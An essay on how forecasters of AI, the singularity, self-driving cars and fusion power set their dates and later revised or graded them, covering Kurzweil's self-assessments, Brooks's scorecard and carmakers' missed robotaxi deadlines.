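American AI depended heavily on one sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA. According to Haigh, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Techopedia reports a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963. ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competition and didn't ask them for specific results. A laboratory could therefore miss a date its director had announced in a speech without breaking any agreement with ARPA.

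The best American evidence that failure led to cuts comes from machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning review of progress. Haigh reports that American funding for the area then dried up. The sponsors had been paying for something they wanted to use, and they didn't need to check anyone's forecast to see that it still wasn't useful after years of work. The review also came eight years before the supposed winter and concerned only one application of computers.

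The general tightening of ARPA funding had a different origin. In 1973, Haigh writes, Congress prohibited the agency from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. People usually call such restrictions the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, who won a first version covering the whole Defense Department in 1969. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The law applied to every subject, and its first version came before Flowers approached Lighthill. Even if the founders of AI had met all their deadlines, they would still have had to show ARPA a military use for their work. Their record may have made that harder, because an official who must defend each grant has more reason to ask what the last one produced.

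### Whether there was a winter

Haigh doubts that AI as a whole suffered in the 1970s. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, in the middle of the supposed winter, it had 3,500, or about 23% growth a year. The parent association grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. Nearly a thousand people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

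These figures show that people weren't abandoning the subject, but they measure interest rather than funding. A student could join SIGART cheaply in the same year that a large laboratory lost a contract. Haigh writes that any slowdown at DARPA hurt a few famous sites most, and that researchers from those sites were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The founders who had made the boldest forecasts worked at those sites, and they may well have sincerely described their own lean decade as the whole field's. Haigh places the real winter later, after a government-funded boom in expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) collapsed in the 1980s. In a second column for Communications of the ACM, he calls that winter a two-decade slump.

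Haigh also points out that people working on graphics, databases and scientific computing made over-optimistic predictions in the same years. They eventually surpassed those predictions, and nobody describes graphics as having gone through a winter. He argues that AI was weaker because the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had produced little that a company would buy. Researchers in that position have to keep persuading one or two rich sponsors that a spectacular success is close. On this account, the field's dependence on so few sponsors caused both the early dates and the vulnerability to cuts, and both would have appeared even if no sponsor ever checked whether a forecast had come true.

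## Singularity dates and how their authors revised them

Writers who predict a singularity depend more on readers than on research councils, so a missed date does not put a laboratory at risk. Their predictions are also well documented, in essays and books that are still easy to find. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented the best-known version of the idea in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA.

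### Vinge's window

In his 1993 talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence "during the next 30 years", because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. But Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore added that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", so that readers would not count the thirty years from whenever they read the text.

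The thirty years ended in March 2023 without anyone having created a superhuman intelligence, so that forecast did not come true. In the abstract, Vinge is more cautious and promises only "the technological means" within thirty years. A defender could argue that the computers of 2023 may have been powerful enough and that nobody had yet written the right program. That reading is less useful as a forecast because it is hard to refute.

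Vinge's window has held up better, since he was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005. He left the window unchanged in the comments he added in 2003 for a reprint, which was reasonable because the window had not yet begun.

The years since 2005 should count for more. If by "surprised" he meant a 10% chance on each side of his range, and he spread the other 80% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, then he gave superhuman intelligence a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without it, someone who holds this forecast and has learned nothing else should lower that probability to about 55%. In practice, she has also seen AI systems improve quickly, which may well outweigh the years that passed without superhuman intelligence.

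Vinge also left room for argument about what would count as superhuman intelligence. One of his routes to it was a computer interface so intimate that its users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". By 2030 somebody will probably claim that a scientist working with a good AI system fits this description, and Vinge, who died in 2024, can't settle the question.

### The dates Kurzweil kept

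Ray Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for more than twenty years. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him as saying that in 1999 he first predicted a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. To pass, a machine has to hold a written conversation without the other person being able to tell that it is a machine. He recalls that attendees at a Stanford conference on his claim thought it would take a hundred years. In 2005 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

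He repeated the first one at a San Francisco conference in April 2026. Lee (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, reports him saying that the definition of AGI may be vague, but AGI will certainly arrive by 2029. He is writing a book for publication that year, whose title translates roughly as "AGI Is Here!".

Kurzweil has revised one of his other dates, the one by which he expects medical progress to add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. After that, he thinks, nobody will have to die of ageing.

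| Milestone | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Computers reach human level | 2029 (stated in 1999) | 2029 at the latest (stated in 2026) |
| Singularity | 2045 (stated in 2005) | 2045 (stated in 2024) |
| Medicine adds a year of life expectancy per year | About 2029 (stated in 2016) | 2032 (stated in 2026) |

In 2026 he put the current gain at four months per year. Lee compares the 2016 and 2026 predictions for this milestone and reports no explanation for the change, so it looks like a quiet revision. The change is small, since the 2026 prediction is only three years later than the 2016 one.

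The first row of the table also doesn't show that the milestone for 2029 has become less exact. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a computing pioneer, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 and negotiated detailed rules for the test. The milestone is now AGI, which has no agreed test, and Kurzweil concedes that the term is vague. He could therefore lose the bet in 2029 and still say that AGI had arrived on time.

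### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, even through wars and recessions. He extends these trends and then estimates what people will do with the resulting machines. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made such predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so the first set came due long before either of his main dates.

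In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108, and summarised how all of them had done. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reports that first score in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum. In October 2010 Kurzweil published a longer assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which divided the same material into 147 predictions and discussed each one.

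| Grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | (not used) |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Share correct or essentially correct | 94% | 86% |

His score fell when he went through the predictions in detail, mainly because he now called many more of them only partially correct.

By "essentially correct", Kurzweil meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or couple of years. He defended this category by pointing out that his book had given predictions by decade, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. He gave the example of a film he was making, in which a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil was already arguing, nineteen years before the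 deadline, that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

This argument has some merit. If a computer passed in 2033, Kurzweil would have been much closer than anyone who said it would never happen. But he would have been further off than a forecaster who said 2035, and comparing him only with his most sceptical critics ignores forecasters like that. He also wrote in the same document that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and by that standard four years can matter a great deal. Rennie remarked that anyone who had launched a product expecting real-time speech translation to become widespread soon could be in trouble.

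Some of his overdue predictions deserve leniency. He had expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, which one critic called "wildly, laughably wrong". That speed was nearly eight times that of the fastest computer of 2010, but IBM was due to switch on a machine that fast in 2012. An eightfold shortfall is three doublings, so if speed doubles every year, the forecast was about three years early.

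Other grades Kurzweil gave himself are harder to defend. He marked as correct his prediction that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but he cited a forecast that the main new type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

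A good test for loose readings like these, from IEEE Spectrum, is whether the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that people would carry small devices that did a computer's work, some of his listeners probably already carried one.

### What other people made of the same predictions

Stuart Armstrong organised an independent grading and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum on Reddit. Nine people made 531 assessments, working through the statements in random order, and one of them graded all 172.

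The graders marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Armstrong gave predictions until the end of 2011 to come true. He told the graders to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. He also told them not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt or mark down predictions for seeming obvious.

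A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, graded the same book with nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to grade. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 graders. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Predictions and graders | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
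|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| For 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The predictions for 2019 did much worse, largely because Kurzweil expected convincing virtual reality. He thought phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and people would be able to see and touch artificial environments. One of the two predictions that did best was that a human underclass would still exist.

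### One prediction, graded twice

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would still use keyboards but would create most text by dictating to speech-recognition software, which would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists.

Kurzweil graded this prediction "partially correct". He accepted that people did not dictate most text, but noted that a dictation program for the iPhone had appeared in December 2009 and become one of the phone's most popular free applications. He expected dictation to become more common. In his discussion, he did not address the claim about human transcriptionists.

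This was one of ten randomly chosen predictions that Armstrong graded himself before he recruited anyone. He marked it false because keyboards were everywhere, he had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length, and an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology showed that the software was far less accurate than people.

The two men agreed on the main fact, that most people still typed, but disagreed about how much credit to give for the rest. A grader who split the prediction into its three claims would find only the one requiring the least foresight true, that keyboards would remain in use.

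Armstrong, the outside grader, was not always stricter than Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave himself only "partially correct" for predicting that people would do routine business by talking to animated computer characters. Armstrong rated the prediction weakly true, because Apple had released its voice assistant, Siri, by the end of 2011.

### Why the scores differ so much

The dates explain little of the gap, since Kurzweil and Armstrong both allowed about two extra years. How they divided the text into predictions matters more, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if Armstrong's 25 additional statements all came from splitting Kurzweil's predictions, and all were false, Kurzweil's 86% would fall only to 74%.

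Most of the rest of the gap must come from how the graders read words such as "common" and what they believed about the world. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil called a product "common" once people could buy it, regardless of its price or how few people did. Another noted that ordinary volunteers may not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil may think products are more widespread than they are. Both errors would widen the gap. Armstrong's rule against giving the benefit of the doubt would widen it further, but the rule is sensible because a reader in 1999 couldn't have known which meaning would later favor the prediction.

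The outside scores are imprecise. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points on the same book, and all the volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading. A stricter experiment would have hidden the author's name and mixed in reversed predictions to see how many of those the graders would accept. Still, the two groups' scores were much closer to each other than to Kurzweil's own.

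Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. This seems fair, but nobody has calculated how many statements of this kind would come true by chance. Many of them depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also inflate the score. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction got half marks.

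### What the misses imply for 2029

Kurzweil may be right but early. If his predictions come true about ten years late, the one for 2029 should come true in about 2039. If they take twice as long as he expected, counting from 1999, it should come true in 2059. His predictions for 2019 will help distinguish these patterns, because most of them should come true by 2029 if they are ten years late, and by 2039 if they take twice as long.

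There is also some reason to think that neither delay applies to AI. A reader who reviewed Kurzweil's predictions in 2020 thought he had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but considerably more accurate about software, including speech recognition and translation, which had improved greatly in the previous few years. Human-level AI depends mostly on software. Many forecasters also now give dates close to 2029, which makes that date much less eccentric than it was in 1999. Kurzweil may therefore have been right to keep it.

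Kurzweil has not explained why his earlier misses do not change his forecast. He marked only 2% of his predictions as wrong, so his own scoring gave him little to learn from. RIA Novosti reports that he still claims to be 86% accurate, which matches his score from 2010, before his predictions for 2019 could be assessed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) advised readers to pay more attention to Kurzweil's model of exponential trends than to his own judgement, because he did not seem to make good use of feedback.

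### Disowning a date, or refusing to give one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute and wrote about the singularity as a very young man, has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He concedes more than Kurzweil ever has, but this is less informative than an open revision, because someone who rejects all his early writing at once doesn't have to say which assumption made a particular date wrong.

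Yudkowsky has since argued that naming particular years harms one's thinking, because the number tends to be worse than the intuition behind it. That may be true of him, and a forecaster who has been badly wrong has good reason to distrust his own numbers. But if he gives no year, his readers can no longer check his warnings against a date. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a much better check than a named year alone, because it has written rules, a deadline and money at stake.

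The communities that had formed around these ideas survived the near-term misses. By 2010 Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training, according to IEEE Spectrum. On LessWrong, where many people shared his interest in superhuman AI, readers volunteered to check his record. Nine of the 18 people who offered to grade his 2009 predictions did so, and in 2020 there were 34 graders. One commenter on the 2013 results objected that the world would do better to try to make the predictions come true than to count the failures.

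## Missed deadlines for self-driving cars

Companies announced dates for self-driving cars in press releases and at investor events, and some of these cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Researchers can therefore measure how late the cars arrived, which nobody can yet do for human-level AI. The industry also has a shared vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering standards body that sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving they do.

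| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set areas and conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |
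| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A company that promises level 4 self-driving can still choose the streets and weather its cars drive in, which level 5 doesn't allow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company yet claims to have reached level 5.

### Promises and outcomes

In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume" level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 (press release reprinted in Electrek, 2016). *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016) quoted Ford's chief executive as saying that the company was not "in a race to be first". Two months later Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said that every car Tesla was then building was capable of level 5, and that one could drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher,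 2016). General Motors (GM), which had bought the start-up Cruise for more than $1 billion, told investors in November 2017 that it expected to have self-driving cars on city streets in 2019 (Vanian, 2017).

Musk made his best-known promise at an investor day in April 2019. According to Deccan Chronicle (2019), he said driverless robotaxis would operate in some US markets in 2020. He also said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road by then. Fortune (2019) took this to mean a million cars that had the right equipment but still needed a software update, which is much easier to achieve than running a million taxis.

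| Who, and when | Promise | Deadline | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume level 4 vehicle for ride sharing | 2021 | Ford gave up the plan in 2022 | Never arrived |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; Tesla later called the drive "upcoming" | No new date in that announcement |
| GM, November 2017 | Self-driving taxis on city streets | 2019 | Cruise had a public service in San Francisco by 2023; GM disbanded Cruise in 2024 | Up to four years |
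| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis without drivers in some US markets | 2020 | Service in Austin from June 2025 with a Tesla employee on board; rides without one in 2026 | Four and a half years, or at least five without the employee |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,500 Teslas registered for driverless use in Texas in November 2026 | Almost six years so far |
| Tesla, 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only | Almost a year so far |
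| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities, making ten | End of 2026 | 14 cities by September 2026 | None |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the only one in the table that met its date. But it set that date only about a year ahead, when it already ran the same service in five cities. Ford and GM predicted, two to five years ahead, when they would finish something that nobody had yet built. The table therefore suggests that a short-range date from a company already running the service deserves more trust, but it gives little evidence about whether Waymo's managers are better forecasters.

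Brooks collected twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines that passed by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true, even late. He chose them to show how strong the hype was, so they aren't a fair sample of the industry's predictions. They also weren't independent, because they relied on the same technology.

### How the companies responded

Cruise announced its delay in July 2019, five months before its deadline. Its chief executive, Dan Ammann, wrote that the cars needed more testing and that the "move fast and break things" motto "certainly doesn't cut it" for safety-critical systems, according to Claims Journal's *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) described the news as embarrassing for GM but consistent with GM chief executive Mary Barra's vow not to launch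 until the company could prove that the cars were safer than human drivers.

This was close to an open revision, since Cruise named the old date and gave a reason, though it set no new deadline. The reason was also part of the original forecast. When GM announced the 2019 date, Ammann told investors that the timing for removing the driver would depend on safety. But he could have said in 2017 how safe the cars had to be and how he would measure it. Without a figure, investors couldn't tell whether Cruise was being cautious or was far behind.

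Cruise later opened its service to the public, and Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the downtown area of a major city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian for tens of feet after another car had hit her. Brooks writes that the company was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems. GM suspended Cruise's operations late that year and disbanded the company in December 2024. The accident and Cruise's handling of it did far more damage than the missed 2019 deadline, which had not stopped investors from backing the company. Cruise had raised $7.25 billion in the year before it announced the delay.

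Ford gave up on driverless cars more quickly. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing their driverless system, and it closed in October 2022. Ford turned to driver assistance instead, effectively conceding that its plan for 2021 had failed.

Every year from 2017 to 2023, Tesla's Elon Musk predicted that some form of full self-driving would arrive by the end of that year. The wording changed, from a drive across the country to a car safer than a human driver, but the expected wait was always about a year or less. Even if he had given each date only an even chance, the probability of missing all seven would have been 1 in 128. He usually sounded much surer, and in February 2019 he said he was certain. Someone who didn't know the rate of progress should have predicted a longer wait after each miss. In July 2023 Musk admitted that he had been wrong before and might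 be wrong again, but he still predicted success by the end of that year.

Some of these changes were quiet revisions. Digital Trends' *Tesla revives its plan for a coast-to-coast autonomous drive* describes a letter Tesla sent to shareholders after the 2017 deadline, which promised that the "upcoming" drive would show a major leap forward. That sentence did not mention that Tesla had announced the drive before. Quiet revisions continued after the Austin launch. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that the service there would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November he was promising to double the fleet, which had started at about 30.

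Tesla eventually ran taxis without a safety monitor inside, so the defence that only the timing was wrong, which Tetlock's experts also used, was partly right in Musk's case. People who concluded after 2020 that Tesla would never do so were wrong too. Still, Musk's supporters had little reason to believe any particular year he named.

### Clarification and redefinition

After missing a deadline, a company may change its wording to describe more exactly what its car does. This is an honest technical clarification if the company accepts that its original promise is still unmet. If the company treats the lesser achievement as fulfilling that promise, it is redefining the milestone.

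Tesla sold its most advanced driver-assistance package as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The package is level 2 under the SAE scheme because the driver must watch the road at all times. Adding "Supervised" to the name was an overdue clarification of this requirement.

Tesla's launch in Austin comes closer to redefining the milestone. In January 2025 Musk promised a paid service with "unsupervised" self-driving in June. The service opened on 22 June with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Tesla met the deadline only if the promise is read without the word "unsupervised", which was the difficult part to achieve.

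UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, now expects privately owned Teslas to drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027. They will do so only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network, and only in the areas it already covers. That would be level 4, whereas Musk claimed level 5 in 2016. Tesla has also told owners of cars with its HW3 computer that the hardware can't support unsupervised driving. Tesla was fitting HW3 in April 2019, when Musk told investors that all the cars in production already had what they needed. Late software alone therefore can't explain why the million robotaxis forecast for 2020 didn't appear.

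Ford, by contrast, had promised level 4 from the start, so a service confined to mapped streets would have met its promise. Whether a limited service area counts as a retreat depends on what each company had said.

The ordinary meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed, without any one company announcing it. Brooks recalls that in 2018 people imagined a family car that would go wherever they told it, with no driver on board or operating it remotely. They now use the term for a taxi service like Uber, but without a human at the wheel.

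These services still rely on people in remote operations centres. When a Waymo car can't work out what to do, it asks one of them for advice, and the person replies with a high-level instruction but doesn't steer the car. Brooks argues that level 4 does not allow for this. A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the weakness of the arrangement. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the backlog of requests left cars standing in intersections.

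How much this help matters depends on how often the cars need it. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it was every few miles. In California's data for the third quarter of 2026, analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. That is much less often than every few miles, although the count may leave out advice that a car received while still moving. There were about 4 stops per 100 rides, so most rides had none. It seems fair to call such a service driverless, as long as the company discloses the help.

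### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025. In early September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

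Tesla's robotaxi fleet is much smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. As late as June 2026, Tesla had roughly 50 vehicles in Austin and Waymo had more than 250, according to city officials cited in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). In September, Tesla began public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
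| Driverless service | 14 US cities (September 2026) | Parts of five cities in Texas and three in Florida (November 2026) |
| Total miles with nobody supervising from inside the car | More than 200 million | Nearly 2 million by the end of September |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, November 2026 | 1,321 | 1,507 |
| Driverless rides in California, September 2026 | 1,528,823 | None, because a safety driver is on board |

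The Texas figures come from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which warns that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Mileage is a better measure of experience, and Waymo's was about a hundred times Tesla's. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's total had been only 380,000 miles in late July, so the gap may narrow quickly.

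Waymo's service also still needs much improvement. It gave 1.5 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year before, but its cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger. It had also stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the slightest contact, which was the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The companies had promised in the 2010s to make cars that needed no driver, and Waymo's cars largely meet that description. It is still uncertain whether Waymo can run them cheaply enough to replace ordinary taxis.

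### What the missed deadlines cost

Tesla shareholders sued in February 2023, claiming that Musk had misled them about when the company's cars would drive themselves. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024 but left the shareholders free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "puffery", the legal term for vague optimism that investors shouldn't rely on. The ruling meant that the shareholders had not shown fraud, not that Musk's predictions had been reasonable.

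Lawsuits against Tesla have had mixed results. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue the company as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling left open whether the statement was false, and it makes such cases much harder to bring, because few people will pay a lawyer to recover the price of one software package. Tesla did lose a $243 million case over a 2019 crash. Its marketing of Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system, was closely scrutinized in that case.

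California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had more success because it challenged Tesla's claims about what its cars could already do, not Musk's predicted dates. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV accused the company of misleading advertising, and an administrative judge agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as describing Tesla's product names as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that it repeatedly told buyers the cars were not autonomous and that the DMV had known about the names for years.

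The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it accepted the findings, but it gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any penalty. According to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, Tesla had already added "Supervised" to one name after the DMV brought its case, and it avoided the suspension by also dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing. Tesla still sued the DMV in February 2026, calling the decision "wrongful and baseless", according to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026).

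A company can get into more trouble for misdescribing its current product than for missing a date, which gives executives a reason to talk about what the car will do next year. But a customer who pays today for a feature due next year may lose just as much as one who believes the car already has it.

Tesla's share price doesn't show a clear penalty for missed deadlines either. The shares fell 3.9% on the day of the robotaxi promise in 2019, which Fortune read as a sign of doubt. By late 2026 they were worth many times as much, allowing for splits, although they had fallen 16% between January and 19 November, the day Tesla brought the Cybercab to Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026). Car sales, interest rates and much else also moved the price, so these figures don't isolate the effect of missed deadlines. But they make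 it hard to argue that the misses ruined the company.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks began graduate work in AI in 1976 and later founded a company that sold thousands of robots to factories. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 because he saw so much hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. People feared, for instance, that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. He promised to review his predictions every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

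He uses three forms of date. "NET 2025" means something will happen no earlier than 2025, "BY 2031" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. He never changes the original wording. As each year passes, he adds a comment and colours the date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's comments | Position in late 2026 |
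|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Had not happened by the end of 2023, because humans were helping Cruise's cars | Waymo offers more than this, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Unlikely to happen sooner | Waymo is in 14 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider wants | 2032 | Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", but isn't quite it | Same dispute |
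| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | "Way too optimistic" | Under 8.5% in the first three quarters of 2025 |

In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well overall but were a little too optimistic. He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. His predictions about driverless taxis were certainly more accurate than the executives' were.

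The form of Brooks's predictions makes them easy to get right. Of the 18 in his table on cars, only one includes a date by which the event must happen. The others can be wrong only if the event happens earlier than he predicted. Brooks grades himself more strictly than his notation requires. He marks himself down for electric cars, even though a slow market can't make "no earlier than 2027" wrong.

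His readers complain mostly about how he judges driverless taxis. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion that calvinfo started, one reader accuses him of "rules lawyering" for refusing to count Waymo because humans sometimes help. The reader points out that in 2024 Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement. But a disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode, and a car can ask for remote advice without one, so the figure doesn't cover all the help humans give.

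The complaint is still partly right. For 2032, Brooks predicted a "driverless" service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, and didn't mention remote help. He has a better case that the points aren't arbitrary, since Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he predicted but fall short of what people had expected. This is more honest than marking himself correct, but it also lets him classify an early arrival without admitting that he was too pessimistic, and he invented it after Waymo's service had appeared eight years ahead of his date. A panel of outside graders, like the one Armstrong recruited for Kurzweil, would be a better judge.

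Brooks also makes forecasts outside his tables, and these are harder to score. In January 2024 he wrote that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). None had come by late 2026, but he had only said "may". In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Eight months later, Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public in limited areas of Austin. One of his new predictions for the decade to 2036 is that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

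## Fusion power's receding date as a comparison

Unlike driverless taxis, which arrived late, fusion power still has not arrived, although scientists have been predicting it for about as long as they have predicted human-level AI. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. Reactors usually use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and have to heat this fuel to around 100 million degrees and keep it from escaping or cooling too soon. An old joke says that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. People who doubt AGI forecasts make the same joke about AGI, but with twenty years instead of thirty.

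The number of years in the joke has changed over time. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* describes an unsuccessful search for the joke's origin, which found a version from the 1960s with 50 years and one from 1986 with 25 or 30.

The best-known early forecast of fusion power came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, according to Gateway House. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research centre, told reporters the same week that nobody could forecast a date, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*. A reporter at the next Geneva conference, a few years later, asked Bhabha how long it would take now, and he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

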